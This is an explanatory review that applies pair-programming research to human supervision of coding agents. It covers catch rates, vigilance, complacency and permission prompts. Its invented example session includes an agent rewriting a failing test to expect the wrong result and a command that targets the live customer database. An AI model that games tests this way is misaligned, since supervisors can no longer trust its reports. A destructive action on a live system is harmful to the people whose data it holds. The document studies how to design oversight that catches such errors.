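# Pair programming research and the design of human oversight of coding agents

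## Pair programming, coding agents and how supervision is measured

Pair programming is a way of writing software in which two people work on the same code at one computer. The driver types, while the navigator follows along, asks questions and gives advice. A coding agent is an AI system that plans a software task, edits files and runs commands with little step-by-step direction. The supervisor is the person responsible for an agent's work, whether by planning, watching, approving or reviewing it. Supervisors are in roughly the navigator's position, since both have to notice mistakes in code that someone or something else produces. Researchers have studied human pairs since the 1990s, and their findings may help people supervise agents. How much of this research applies depends on what the two situations have in common, and judging that requires measuring both in the same way.

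### How a pair works

*The Social Dynamics of Pair Programming* (Chong and Hurlbutt, 2007), an observational study of two professional teams, traces the idea of pairing back to the 1950s. Pairing became widely popular through Extreme Programming, a development method that Kent Beck, Ward Cunningham and Ron Jeffries began to work out in 1996. According to the Agile Alliance, an association that promotes methods of this kind, the first article on Extreme Programming appeared in 1998 and presented pairing as a core practice of a team at Chrysler. Williams and Kessler (1999) wrote that the method required programmers to write all production code with a partner. If someone had built even a prototype alone, a pair had to throw it away and write it again. Williams and Kessler saw pairing as a continuous code review, in which the partner looking on notices obvious defects that the typist has missed.

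On one of the teams that Chong and Hurlbutt followed, partners agreed each morning who would drive and then worked at that person's desk. The other team had shared workstations with two keyboards and two mice. In one session there, a programmer the study calls Anthony is typing a new feature and runs into a complication in handling a value of zero. His partner, Ben, wonders whether they need that part of the code at all and suggests adding one every time. Anthony deletes what he had and types Ben's version. The exchange takes a few sentences, and nobody outside the pair sees the clumsier code.

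In Beck's account of the roles, which Chong and Hurlbutt quote, the person at the keyboard looks for the best way to write the piece of code at hand. The partner thinks about whether the whole approach will work, which test cases might still fail, and whether some simplification would make the problem disappear. Beck did not use the words "driver" and "navigator"; the Agile Alliance traces them to a mailing list posting from 2000 or earlier. In *Pair Programming*, a later textbook chapter, Williams writes that the navigator looks for both tactical defects, such as typos and calls to the wrong method, and strategic defects, where the design will end up failing its purpose. Williams suggests that the navigator might see strategic defects better because someone less deeply involved in the code can be more objective about it. Shore (2010), in *The Art of Agile Development*, a practitioner's handbook,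 adds that partners switch roles fluidly and talk constantly. Chong and Hurlbutt's own observations contradict a good part of this textbook account.

### One session with an agent

The session below is invented, but it works as described in *Choose a permission mode*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. A developer wants a website to lock an account for 15 minutes after five failed logins. A person can catch an error at six points.

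1. The developer starts in plan mode. The agent reads the code and writes a proposal, and Claude Code blocks edits until the developer accepts it. The plan keeps the count of failed logins in each server's memory. The site runs on four servers, so an attacker would get five guesses on each. The developer sends the plan back with a correction. Accepting or rejecting the proposed approach before work starts is called plan approval, and mistakes are cheap to fix here because no code exists yet.
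2. The developer accepts the new plan and chooses to approve edits one at a time. Before each change the agent stops and shows a permission prompt, a request for approval of one action before it runs. One edit locks the account after the sixth failure instead of the fifth.
3. Another prompt asks to run a command that adds a column to the database. The command names the live customer database where it should name the test copy. Later review could find this mistake but could not stop the command from having run.
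4. Between prompts the developer can watch the output and interrupt. A test fails, and the output shows the agent changing the test to expect the wrong result.
5. When the agent has finished, the developer reads the changes and tries the feature. The count does not go back to zero after a successful login.
6. The agent submits a pull request, a finished set of code changes for review before the team merges it into the main code. A colleague who saw none of the session notices that the lockout message reveals which e-mail addresses have accounts.

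Some of these points now disappear unless the developer asks for them. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the developer. It aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the developer's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer. In the invented session, the classifier would be the one to stop the command against the live database. The classifier isn't meant to catch ordinary bugs, so the off-by-one edit would probably remain until somebody read the code at the fifth or sixth point.

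### Counting what a checker catches

The catch rate is the share of real errors or dangerous actions that a checker stops. Suppose an agent asks for approval of 10 dangerous actions and 200 harmless ones. If the supervisor refuses 6 of the dangerous actions, the catch rate is 60%. If the supervisor also refuses 20 of the harmless ones, the false alarm rate is 10%. The false alarm rate matters because anyone can reach a catch rate of 100% by refusing everything.

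Psychologists combine the two rates using signal detection theory, which *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains in a short primer. The theory distinguishes between sensitivity (d′), which is how well a person can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before refusing. In the simplest version, d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For the supervisor above, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5.

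Now suppose that the catch rate halves over a later batch with the same mix of requests. The catch rate alone does not reveal what went wrong:

| What happened | Dangerous requests refused (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 200) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 6 | 20 | 1.5 |
| The supervisor became more reluctant to refuse anything | 3 | 4 | 1.5 |
| The supervisor became worse at telling the two apart | 3 | 24 | 0.7 |
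| The supervisor approved half the requests unread | 3 | 10 | 1.1 |

These faults call for different remedies, but researchers often cannot tell them apart in real data. Klein and Feltmate (2025) point out in *The vigilance decrement* that a spell of not looking at all resembles a mixture of a loss of sensitivity and a change of criterion. Skinner and Giesbrecht add that if a person raises almost no false alarms to begin with, the false alarm rate has no room to fall, so a change of criterion looks the same as a loss of sensitivity.

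An approval rate doesn't measure the share of dangerous requests a supervisor catches. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of the plans they see. The company takes the first figure as a sign that many people click without reading, but a perfect supervisor in the example would also approve 95% of requests (200 out of 210). To compute a catch rate, a researcher has to know which requests were dangerous, usually by having planted them.

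Two people will find more errors than one even if they never speak to each other. Some experiments therefore compare real pairs with nominal pairs, in which two people work separately and the researcher combines their results afterwards. If each person catches 60% of errors and their misses are independent, together they will miss 40% of 40%, or 16%. An error that both miss more often than independent checking would predict is a shared blind spot.

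Many experiments report a standardized effect size, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group). If pairs average 75 points on a test, solo programmers average 70 and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.5.

### Three ways of ceasing to check

The vigilance decrement is the fall in a person's catch rate as a monitoring task goes on. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in 1948 with a task that simulated a radar operator's watch. People watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and pressed a button when it made an occasional double jump. According to Klein and Feltmate's history of the research, catch rates reliably declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be attentive had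 no effect. The finding is one of the most robust in cognitive psychology, though Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research* that its cause is still disputed after more than 75 years.

Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system because it usually works. The first experimental evidence came from a simple flight simulation, summarized in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017). People who monitored the engines themselves detected over 70% of faults. When an automatic system took over the monitoring and they had two other tasks to do by hand, they detected far fewer of its failures. People who only had to watch the automatic system showed no such drop, so competing work seems to be part of the cause. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the research,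 found complacency in both beginners and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Complacency is also more likely with highly reliable systems, according to research summarized in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a request or signal that keeps recurring without consequence. The standard definition, repeated in *Habituation to pain*, excludes weakening caused by tired senses or muscles. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" to describe people no longer paying attention to what they approve, but if habituation is the cause, "fatigue" is strictly the wrong word. The response partly recovers when the signal stops for a while. *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)* also lists two conditions under which it weakens faster: when the signal is mild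 and when it comes at short intervals. Permission prompts are mild and frequent, but clicking "approve" is very different from a pupa's reflexes, so the parallel is only suggestive.

A supervisor may approve a dangerous command because of the vigilance decrement, complacency or habituation. If the cause is the vigilance decrement, the same person would probably have stopped the command ten minutes into the session. A complacent supervisor can trust an agent too much from the first minute, particularly with other work open on the screen. Habituation is a response to the recurring prompt, so someone who no longer reads prompts may still read a plan carefully. Anthropic's rejection rates, 3% for prompts and 39% for plans, fit that pattern, but the gap would also appear if plans contained more to object to. Recovery after a break does little to identify the cause, because both the vigilance decrement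 and habituation ease with rest.

### How an agent differs from a human driver

In pair programming, the human driver types slowly enough for the navigator to read each line as it appears. A coding agent can change several files in the time a person needs to read one. Agents that ask for permission can require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic. Findings about navigators who read everything may therefore not apply to supervisors who read only some of the changes.

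Agents can also work alone for a long time. Anthropic describes developers leaving agents to run for hours, and Nuro has research agents working overnight. Most stretches are short, though. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes. A supervisor may also run several agents at once. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers and found that some planned the next job or supervised other agents while one agent worked, and one participant mentioned watching YouTube. A navigator sits beside a single driver and would find it awkward to turn to something else.

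Human programmers tire, get stuck and stop to think. Chong and Hurlbutt describe pair programming as a series of short bursts, with pauses in which the partners discuss what to do next. These pauses give the navigator a rest and a chance to object, but they may not occur with a coding agent. An agent does not tire, and according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's auto mode nudges it to continue without stopping for clarifying questions.

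Finally, the supervisor of an agent rarely takes over the keyboard. One pair in Chong and Hurlbutt's study passed control back and forth three times in two and a half minutes. By contrast, only 40 of the 1,114 excerpts that Park and colleagues collected from developers' discussions on Reddit were about fixing the agent's code by hand. What people write about may differ from what they do, but logs of actual work also show that people often don't intervene. In *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026) examined 7,581 pull requests written by GitHub's agent. Developers sometimes added their own changes, but 58% of the pull requests had no human intervention. A navigator who may have to type within a minute has a strong reason to keep up with the code. Whether a supervisor does too depends on the role allocation, which is the rule for what work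 the person and the agent each do and when they switch.

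## The 295-consultant experiment on when pairing improves correctness

In early experiments, pairs looked better than solo programmers on almost every measure. John Nosek reported one of these experiments in *The Case for Collaborative Programming* (1998). He gave fifteen full-time programmers up to 45 minutes to write a script that checked the consistency of a database. Five worked alone and ten worked in pairs. Nosek reported that all the pairs outperformed the soloists and were more confident in their solutions. But five pairs is a tiny sample, and Oručević (2009), in the master's thesis *Quality definitions and measurements in software engineering experiments on pair programming*, points out that Nosek himself rated the programs' readability and functionality.

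Even the time that Nosek's pairs saved is uncertain. *Strengthening the Case for Pair Programming* (Williams, Kessler and colleagues, 2000) reports that the pairs finished 40% faster and spent 60% more programmer time. Those figures are inconsistent, because two people who finish in 40% less time spend only 20% more time between them. *Pair programming vs side by side programming* reports 30% less time and 40% more effort, which are consistent.

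Williams and colleagues ran their own experiment in 1999 with 41 senior students at the University of Utah. Over six weeks, 14 pairs and 13 soloists wrote the same four programs. The pairs passed between 86% and 94% of the test cases, depending on the program, and the soloists between 70% and 78%. Pairs spent 60% more programmer hours than soloists on the first assignment, but the gap later shrank to as little as 15%. The researchers balanced the two groups by grades but not by interest in pairing, which all 28 students in the pairs had expressed. Some soloists handed in their work late or not at all. Williams and colleagues attributed the pairs' punctuality to the pressure partners exert on each other, but students who liked their method might have worked harder anyway.

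### A coffee machine designed in two ways

*Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise* (Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues, 2007) reports a much larger experiment. The researchers hired 295 professional Java consultants from 29 companies in Norway, Sweden and the UK for one day each. Ninety-nine worked alone and the other 196 formed 98 pairs. A project manager at each company rated its consultants as junior, intermediate or senior, as if assigning them to a real project. Both members of each pair had the same rating.

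All participants changed a small program, of 200 to 300 lines, that runs a coffee machine. The four changes, such as adding a coin return button or a new drink, each built on the one before. The program came in two versions that did the same job, and Arisholm's lecture slides, *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design*, list the parts of each. The simple version has seven classes (the units into which a Java program divides its code), and one of them, the front panel, contains most of the logic, including the price of every drink, the ingredients and how to make each product. The complex version spreads the same information over 12 classes. The front panel takes the selection and the payment, then hands over to a product, which stores its own price and recipe. The recipe controls what the dispensers pour.

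Code can be "complex" in this sense and still be well written. Arisholm quotes two well-known software designers, Rebecca Wirfs-Brock and Alistair Cockburn, who both prefer the version with the spread-out knowledge. According to Arisholm, beginners find this version hard because they understand code by mentally tracing it step by step, and here the trace keeps jumping from class to class.

Arisholm and colleagues scored correctness as all or nothing. According to Oručević, a solution counted as correct only if all four changes worked, with at most cosmetic differences in the output. A script ran the tests, and reviewers then checked the code for serious logical errors that the tests had missed. This is a harsh way to grade programmers, but it suits a comparison with agents because a single wrong command from an agent can do damage.

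The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers tested the soloists and the pairs at different times. The solo data come from an earlier experiment in 2001 and 2002, and the pairs took part in 2004 and 2005. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a version of the program, but they could not randomly assign them to solo or pair work because they recruited the two groups about three years apart. To compensate, they had every consultant first solve the same practice problem alone, and they used the time each person took to adjust statistically for differences in skill.

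The adjustment would remove the effect of having faster programmers in the later group, but it might not remove other differences between the groups. Managers in 2004 may have meant something different by "junior" than managers in 2001 did. If young programmers had also learned more about spread-out designs in the meantime, they would have improved mainly on the complex version, and that would look exactly like a benefit of pairing for juniors on complex code.

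### Who gained from a partner

Overall, pairs produced 7% more correct solutions than soloists and finished 8% sooner. Because two people were working, pairing took 84% more effort (2 × 0.92 = 1.84). Its effect on correctness varied widely with seniority and complexity. Pairing raised the number of correct solutions by 73% among juniors and 4% among intermediates, but lowered it by 8% among seniors. Pairing also raised correctness by 48% on the complex version and lowered it by 16% on the simple version.

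These percentages are relative to solo programmers of the same level. *The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dybå and colleagues, 2009), a later meta-analysis with three of the same authors, also gives the soloists' success rates, which we can use to estimate the pairs' rates. Juniors working alone on the complex version got everything right 34% of the time. Junior pairs did 149% better, which means they succeeded about 85% of the time (34% × 2.49). Seniors working alone on the same version succeeded 81% of the time.

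| Level and version | Correct alone | Change in correctness with a partner | Approximate rate for pairs | Change in time | Change in effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors, simple | 63% | +32% | 83% | +4% | +109% |
| Juniors, complex | 34% | +149% | 85% | +6% | +112% |
| Intermediates, simple | 87% | −29% | 62% | −39% | +22% |
| Intermediates, complex | 41% | +92% | 79% | −16% | +68% |
| Seniors, simple | 86% | −13% | 75% | −23% | +55% |
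| Seniors, complex | 81% | −2% | 79% | +8% | +115% |

Two juniors working as a pair did about as well as one senior on code that most juniors working alone got wrong. They also succeeded more often than separate work would predict, since at least one of two juniors working independently would succeed only 56% of the time. (*The Productivity Paradox of Pair Programming* describes an experiment that compared student pairs with nominal pairs, meaning students who worked separately and whose results were combined.) Juniors and intermediates on the complex version were the only groups whose correctness rose by more than their effort.

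The 149% increase is based on few people. According to Arisholm's slides, only 15 juniors worked alone on the complex version, so their 34% success rate represents about five people. One more success would have lowered the increase to about 110%, and one fewer would have raised it to about 220%. The benefit is probably real, but its exact size is unreliable.

On the simple version, intermediate and senior pairs finished 39% and 23% sooner than soloists, but they produced correct solutions less often. Intermediate pairs did no better on correctness than juniors working alone. Arisholm and colleagues did not find a statistically significant difference in correctness on the simple version, so chance could explain the decline. The decline is therefore weak evidence that experienced partners rush easy work or trust each other too much, and weak support for the statement by Hannay and colleagues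 that the time saved on simple tasks comes with "noticeably lower quality". The statistically significant results are the 84% rise in effort overall, the 48% rise in correctness on the complex version and the 20% saving in time on the simple one.

The evidence on expertise is weaker than the evidence on complexity. Arisholm and colleagues report that the gain in correctness on the complex version applied mainly to juniors, but their test of whether the effect on correctness depended on expertise was inconclusive, according to Oručević. The table also shows a large gain for intermediates on the complex version. Their average gain was only 4% because they did worse in pairs on the simple version.

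Across the six groups, the soloists' success rate predicts the effect of pairing better than either expertise or complexity does alone. Pairing improved correctness in the three groups whose soloists succeeded 63% of the time or less, and reduced it, by a little or a lot, in the three whose soloists succeeded at least 81% of the time. A partner probably helps most where there are many errors to prevent, but part of this pattern may be due to chance. If 15 soloists happen to have a bad day, pairing will look more helpful than it is. Luck may have contributed to the solo intermediates' fall from 87% on one version to 41% on the other, since seniors fell only from 86% to 81%.

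Hannay and colleagues suggest that the juniors gained because they had to talk. Experts usually start from an idea of what a program should do and look up details only when they need them, while beginners start from the details and can get lost. Having to justify an idea to a partner may push a junior towards the expert's approach, and earlier research found that people solve problems better when they explain their reasoning aloud. If so, the conversation matters more than the division into driver and navigator. The experiment did not test this, since it had no group of juniors who explained their reasoning aloud while working alone.

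### The average over 18 experiments

Arisholm and colleagues found a modest overall gain of 7%, while other experiments had reported much larger gains. Hannay and colleagues combined 18 experiments, including those of Nosek, Williams and Arisholm. Thirteen used only students. Fourteen measured quality, usually by the number of tests passed or tasks solved, but sometimes by grades or code complexity.

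Hannay and colleagues converted each result into a standardized effect size and took a weighted average in two ways. In the fixed model, every experiment estimates the same true effect, so they weighted each result by 1/v, where v is the variance due to sampling error. In the random model, the true effect differs from one setting to another, so they weighted each result by 1/(v + τ²), where τ² is the variance between the true effects. They estimated τ² for quality at 0.14. If v is 0.02 for a large experiment and 0.20 for a small one, the large experiment counts ten times as much under the fixed model but only about twice as much under the random model.

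Pairs produced better work than soloists, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations under the fixed-effects model and 0.33 under the random-effects model. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.33 means that the average pair does better than about 63% of soloists. Pairs also finished sooner, by 0.40 standard deviations under the fixed-effects model and 0.54 under the random-effects model.

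Small experiments with disappointing results may go unpublished, which would make these averages too high. Hannay and colleagues checked for this with a funnel plot, which plots each experiment's effect against its precision. If no results are missing, large experiments should cluster near the true effect and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides of it. For quality, there were few small experiments on the low side to balance those with large benefits.

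A method called trim and fill estimates what the average would be if the missing experiments existed:

1. It removes the most extreme small experiments from the crowded side until the remaining dots are symmetrical.
2. It takes the center of those dots as a new estimate of the effect.
3. It puts the removed experiments back and adds an invented mirror image of each one. If the center is 0.1 and a small experiment found an effect of 0.9, its mirror image gets −0.7.
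4. It calculates the average again, with the invented experiments included.

For quality, this procedure added six hypothetical experiments to the 14 real ones. The average effect fell from 0.23 to 0.03 under the fixed model and from 0.33 to 0.07 under the random model. With an effect of 0.07, the average pair would do better than only 53% of soloists. Neither corrected average differs significantly from zero.

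Pairing may still improve quality, because trim and fill detects an imbalance between small and large experiments but can't identify the cause. The small experiments may really have produced larger effects because they used different tasks or measures. The result also depends on how the method finds the center. The corrected figures above used the fixed model for the trimming step. When Hannay and colleagues used the random model for trimming as well, the method found no missing experiments and the average stayed at 0.33. The random model gives small experiments more influence over the center, which makes their results look less lopsided but also makes the model more vulnerable to publication bias, if there is any. Hannay and colleagues therefore recommend treating the correction as a test of how fragile the average is, and the average for quality is clearly fragile. Among the real experiments,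 removing the one by Williams and colleagues changed the average the most.

More seriously, the average mixes situations in which pairing helps with situations in which it does not. An experiment with equal numbers of complex and simple tasks could report a small effect even if pairs did far better on the complex ones, as happened in the coffee machine experiment. About 64% of the variation between the quality results was beyond what chance would produce. Separating experiments on students from those on professionals did not explain it. Only three of the quality experiments used professionals alone, and their combined effect, at 0.26 or 0.37, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

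Other evidence on complexity is thin. In *The Effect of Pairs in Program Design Tasks*, Lui and Nosek gave professionals increasingly complex algorithm design problems, and pairs significantly outperformed soloists in both experiments. In a 2005 experiment with three student teams that paired and two that did not, Vanhanen and Lassenius found that complexity did not affect the extra effort of pairing. In the 295-consultant experiment, by contrast, pairing took 60% more effort on the simple version of the coffee machine and 112% more on the complex one. The student teams worked for 400 hours each, so they had much more time to get used to pairing, but five teams are too few to be conclusive.

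Later reviews have not resolved the question either. *A meta-analysis of pair-programming in computer programming courses* (2017) combined 28 effects from 18 manuscripts and 3,308 students. It examined programming assignments, exams, passing rates and students' attitudes, and found benefits in three of the four. That supports using pairs in teaching, but passing a course is very different from supervising production software. *Personality-based pair programming* (2025) still describes the evidence for universal benefits as mixed, citing publication bias and differences in task complexity.

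### Correct programs and catch rates

Most of these experiments scored the finished program, and none of the results above shows how many errors the navigator caught. A pair's program can be better because the navigator spots mistakes, because the driver takes more care with someone watching, or because the partners chose a better approach before they started typing.

The junior pairs' results don't show what share of failures the navigators prevented, because that depends on how often the pairs would have failed without the navigators' corrections. On the complex version, solo juniors failed 66% of the time and junior pairs about 15%. If drivers made as many fatal mistakes as soloists and navigators did all the rescuing, navigators saved 77% of the programs that would have failed. If talking the problem through had already halved the failures to 33%, navigators saved only 55% of the programs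 that would still have failed. For senior pairs, the calculation gives a negative rate, because they did slightly worse than soloists. Unless that small difference was chance, something else in the collaboration must have cancelled out whatever the navigators caught.

Having a partner may make people less careful. A student in Williams and colleagues' experiment described concentrating hard while driving, but also trusting the partner to notice any mistakes. In Vanhanen and Lassenius's study, pair teams wrote code with fewer defects than solo teams did, but they tested the whole system less carefully and delivered more defects. If supervisors react the same way, a developer who watches an agent closely might skip the final tests because the work already feels checked. Live review would then partly replace later review, and the two together would catch fewer defects than the sum of what each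 catches alone.

### Pairing with a more skilled agent

If an agent acts as a strong partner, the programs juniors produce with it may well improve the most. But these results don't show that juniors will catch the agent's errors, because partners in the coffee machine experiment had the same level of expertise and no junior had to check a senior's work.

Suppose that a junior gets 34% of complex tasks right alone, an agent gets 90% right alone, and the two together get 92% right. Correctness is 171% higher than when the junior works alone, a larger gain than the junior pairs achieved. But almost all of the gain comes from the agent. The junior prevents two of every ten failures the agent would have had alone, a catch rate of 20%. A study of supervision therefore has to compare the supervised agent with the same agent working alone, rather than with an unaided person, the baseline in experiments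 on pairs.

If a partner helps more when the work is more likely to go wrong, watching an agent closely will add little on tasks it nearly always gets right. On the simple version of the coffee machine program, where soloists already succeeded about 86% of the time, pairs of experienced consultants worked faster but were no more likely to get it right. The prediction about agents is reasonably safe for ordinary bugs in routine work, but it doesn't cover rare, damaging actions, such as a command that alters a live database, because the experiment measured only whether the program worked. Watching for such actions can be worthwhile even if the person has only a small chance of stopping one.

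Complex work may contain more errors for a supervisor to find, but the complexity also makes them harder to see. When the logic of the coffee machine program was spread over more classes, the success rate of juniors working alone fell from 63% to 34%, while that of seniors working alone barely changed. The juniors were changing the code, not reviewing it, but a reviewer has to understand it too. An agent that writes well-organized code in many small parts could therefore produce the kind of program that less experienced supervisors find hardest to check. The supervisor's expertise with that particular code probably matters more than how difficult the task is for the agent.

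Two juniors are also unlikely to defer to each other for long, since neither has much reason to think the other knows better, but a person working with a stronger agent has good reason to defer most of the time. *Qualitative Analysis of the Teacher and Student Roles (2025)* describes human pairs with a large knowledge gap as a teacher and a student, each with typical behaviors that break the role. A person supervising a more skilled agent is in the student's position but also has to check the teacher's work. The coffee machine experiment provides no evidence that people do this well.

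If the juniors did better because they had to explain their ideas, as Hannay and colleagues suggest, supervisors might understand more if they had to state in their own words what a plan will do before they approved it. Reading the agent's explanation would not be the same, because in the research they cite, the person solving the problem did the explaining. Detailed design diagrams may also help. Arisholm's slides list them, alongside pairing, as a way to make the complex version easier for novices. An agent can draw such diagrams with almost no effort, whereas adding a human partner on the coffee machine raised the total effort by 84%. Whether either measure raises the catch rate is an open question, and to answer it researchers would have to plant errors in the agent's plans and code.

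## What navigators do in recorded professional sessions

Experiments that score finished programs can't show what the navigator contributed, so several research groups have watched or recorded professional pairs at work. In *Pair Programming and the Mysterious Role of the Navigator*, Bryant, Romero and du Boulay tested two common accounts of the navigator's job against transcripts.

In the first account, the navigator is a reviewer who reads the code as it appears and points out spelling and syntax errors, so the driver can type without worrying about them. In the second, which matches Beck's description of the roles, the navigator is a foreman who thinks about the overall design and the customer's problem and leaves the individual lines to the driver. One person could do both jobs, and Williams's textbook assigns both to the navigator.

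The reviewer account predicts that navigators will mention spelling and syntax more often than drivers do, and the foreman account predicts that they will talk more about the design and the customer's problem.

### Sorting 14,886 sentences

Bryant and colleagues spent a week at each of four companies, two in banking, one in entertainment and one in mobile communications. They recorded 24 one-hour sessions of ordinary work by 18 different pairings. All the programmers had at least six months' experience of pairing commercially. The transcripts contained 14,886 sentences, about 620 an hour, and the researchers put each sentence into one of six categories:

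| Category | What the sentence is about | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Spelling or grammar of the code | Reading out a name letter by letter, or saying "dot" |
| Detailed | A single variable, operation or field | "That's not actually part of the array that we want." |
| Program | A block of code, a group of tests or the program's structure | "We did the content test cases in a similar sort of way." |
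| Bridging | The code and the outside world together | Adding a test to see whether a bank account is valid for a type of transaction |
| Real world | The customer's problem | A phone user who wanders off, has a bath and comes back |
| Vague | Nothing on this scale, or something the transcript doesn't identify | "I know where you're coming from." |

A second person independently coded four of the sessions and agreed with the first coder on 77% of sentences. Two coders will sometimes agree by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Kappa was 0.64, which means the coders would have agreed on about 36% of sentences by chance. Most disagreements happened because the second coder didn't know the projects or the programming languages well enough.

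Only 14 sentences in an average hour, or about 2%, concerned spelling or syntax. Navigators spoke 53% of these and drivers 47%, or about seven an hour each. The recordings didn't support the foreman account either, as Bryant and colleagues found no significant difference between drivers and navigators in how often they talked at each level of abstraction. Both talked most about blocks of the program and rarely mentioned the real world.

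Bryant and colleagues proposed a third account, the "tag team". A driver has to type while keeping in mind the design, the customer's problem and the team's coding standards. In this account, the partners take turns doing this, and much of the navigator's job is to be ready to take over. The pairs switched roles regularly and with little explanation, so the navigators presumably already knew what was going on. The researchers suggest that frequent talk about blocks of code kept the navigators up to date. It may also have helped the drivers connect the line they were typing to its purpose. The study did not test either effect.

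### Why a quiet navigator may still be checking

A navigator who reads every line and finds nothing wrong has no reason to speak. The number of corrections is therefore weak evidence of the catch rate. Suppose navigators corrected seven syntax errors an hour. Their catch rate would be 88% if drivers had left eight errors an hour for them to find, but 10% if drivers had left 70. The true number of corrections was probably below seven, because some of the navigators' sentences about syntax were instructions about what to type next.

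The reviewer account, as Bryant and colleagues define it, also covers only the most trivial errors. In the lockout example from the first section, the agent locked the user out after the sixth failed login instead of the fifth. A navigator who objected to that would be making a "detailed" or "bridging" remark. The study's example of a detailed sentence, about something that doesn't belong in an array, sounds like one programmer correcting another. Navigators may have caught many errors of this kind, but the researchers did not count corrections separately from other talk.

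The vague category is a further difficulty because it contained 57% of all sentences. Bryant and colleagues examined these sentences more closely in four sessions. About 78% were unrelated to level of detail, including remarks about being lost or about the Christmas party. The other 22% referred to something specific, but the researchers could not tell what from the transcript. This second group amounts to about 78 sentences in an average hour, over five times the number about syntax.

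Many of those 78 may have been remarks about something on the screen. The researchers could film at only one of the companies and had no screen recordings, so if a navigator pointed at a line and said "that's wrong", they would have classed the remark as vague. If just 14 of the 78 were navigators pointing out typing errors, the navigators' share of the talk about syntax would rise from 53% to 76%. Syntax would still make up less than 5% of the conversation, so the finding that pairs spend little time discussing it is fairly secure, but the finding that both partners discuss it equally is much less so.

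The evidence against the foreman account is stronger, because a navigator's doubts about the design help only if the driver hears them. But equal amounts of talk could also result from ordinary turn-taking. If the navigator asks a question about the design and the driver answers, each has spoken one sentence at that level, even though only the navigator raised the subject. Bryant and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not analyze who started each change of level.

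Eye tracking is one way to study attention without relying on talk. *An Exploration of Shared Visual Attention in Collaborative Programming* (Pietinen, Bednarik and Tukiainen, 2009) reported early results from using it on pairs. Eye tracking can record which line a programmer looks at, but not whether they understand it.

### The effect of a second keyboard

Chong and Hurlbutt did note who raised each subject. They visited two teams weekly for four months, sat behind the pairs and collected about 40 hours of observations. When partners had similar expertise, drivers and navigators raised broad questions about the approach about equally often. In one session Anthony, who was driving, stopped to ask how they should structure the next piece of code. Under the foreman account, that question would have come from Ben, his navigator.

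The programmers nevertheless described the driver and navigator as having different jobs, and Chong and Hurlbutt thought they were sincere. People surveyed about how they supervise agents could likewise give sincere answers that don't match what they do.

When one partner knew much more than the other, the expert led, regardless of who was typing. In one session, a senior programmer, Ilya, dictated code almost keystroke by keystroke to a newer colleague, Hugh, who typed it and contributed little beyond requests for clarification. In such pairs, the expert also started most of the shifts between detail and strategy. Who thinks about the design therefore depends more on expertise than on who has the keyboard.

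Access to a keyboard seemed to affect navigators' attention. The team with two keyboards per workstation briefly tried using one, at a new colleague's urging. A programmer called Evan said that with his own keyboard he was always thinking about what he wanted to type and when to jump in. Without it, he drank coffee and left the work to his partner. Chong and Hurlbutt also noticed that navigators seemed more easily distracted during the trial.

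This is weak evidence, because the trial was short and involved only a few pairs. The programmers also found the single keyboard frustrating, and that frustration may have reduced their attention. But the trial did compare the same people on the same project. The other team always used one keyboard, usually with one driver for the whole session, and its programmers seemed to find it harder to stay engaged. That team also had larger gaps in expertise, so the keyboard may not have been the reason.

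Having the keyboard also gave the driver an advantage in small disagreements. While Dale was stepping through some code line by line to find a fault, Evan told him to skip ahead. Dale said no and carried on, even after Evan objected again. Drivers sometimes settled minor questions by typing what they preferred, since undoing it then took more effort than agreeing.

The supervisor of an agent faces only part of this problem. A large finished change from an agent is also easier to accept than to dispute, but the agent will usually rewrite it when asked, even if that means discarding an hour's work. Unlike Evan, who noticed what Dale was doing but couldn't change it, a supervisor can probably change what an agent is doing, but has to notice it first.

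### How navigators lose the thread

Plonka, Sharp and Van der Linden (2012), in *Disengagement in pair programming*, analyzed recordings of 21 sessions in industry, looking for periods when one partner stopped trying to solve the task or understand it and left the other to work alone. They identified five reasons:

- Something interrupted the collaboration.
- The partners had divided the work in a way that left one of them with little to do.
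- The task was too simple to need two people.
- An inexperienced partner felt social pressure.
- The pair was short of time.

Sometimes partners agreed that one of them would stop participating, for instance to finish a simple task faster. In other sessions a partner "dropped out" and could no longer follow the work or contribute to it. Novices in this position avoided driving and stopped asking or answering questions. Some told the researchers they worried about slowing their partner down or looking stupid.

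Plonka and colleagues also looked at sessions in which similar circumstances did not lead to disengagement. Partners in these sessions encouraged the novice to drive, talked through what they were doing, gave each other feedback, and asked for clarification. The study was observational, so the pairs may have behaved this way because they were already working well together.

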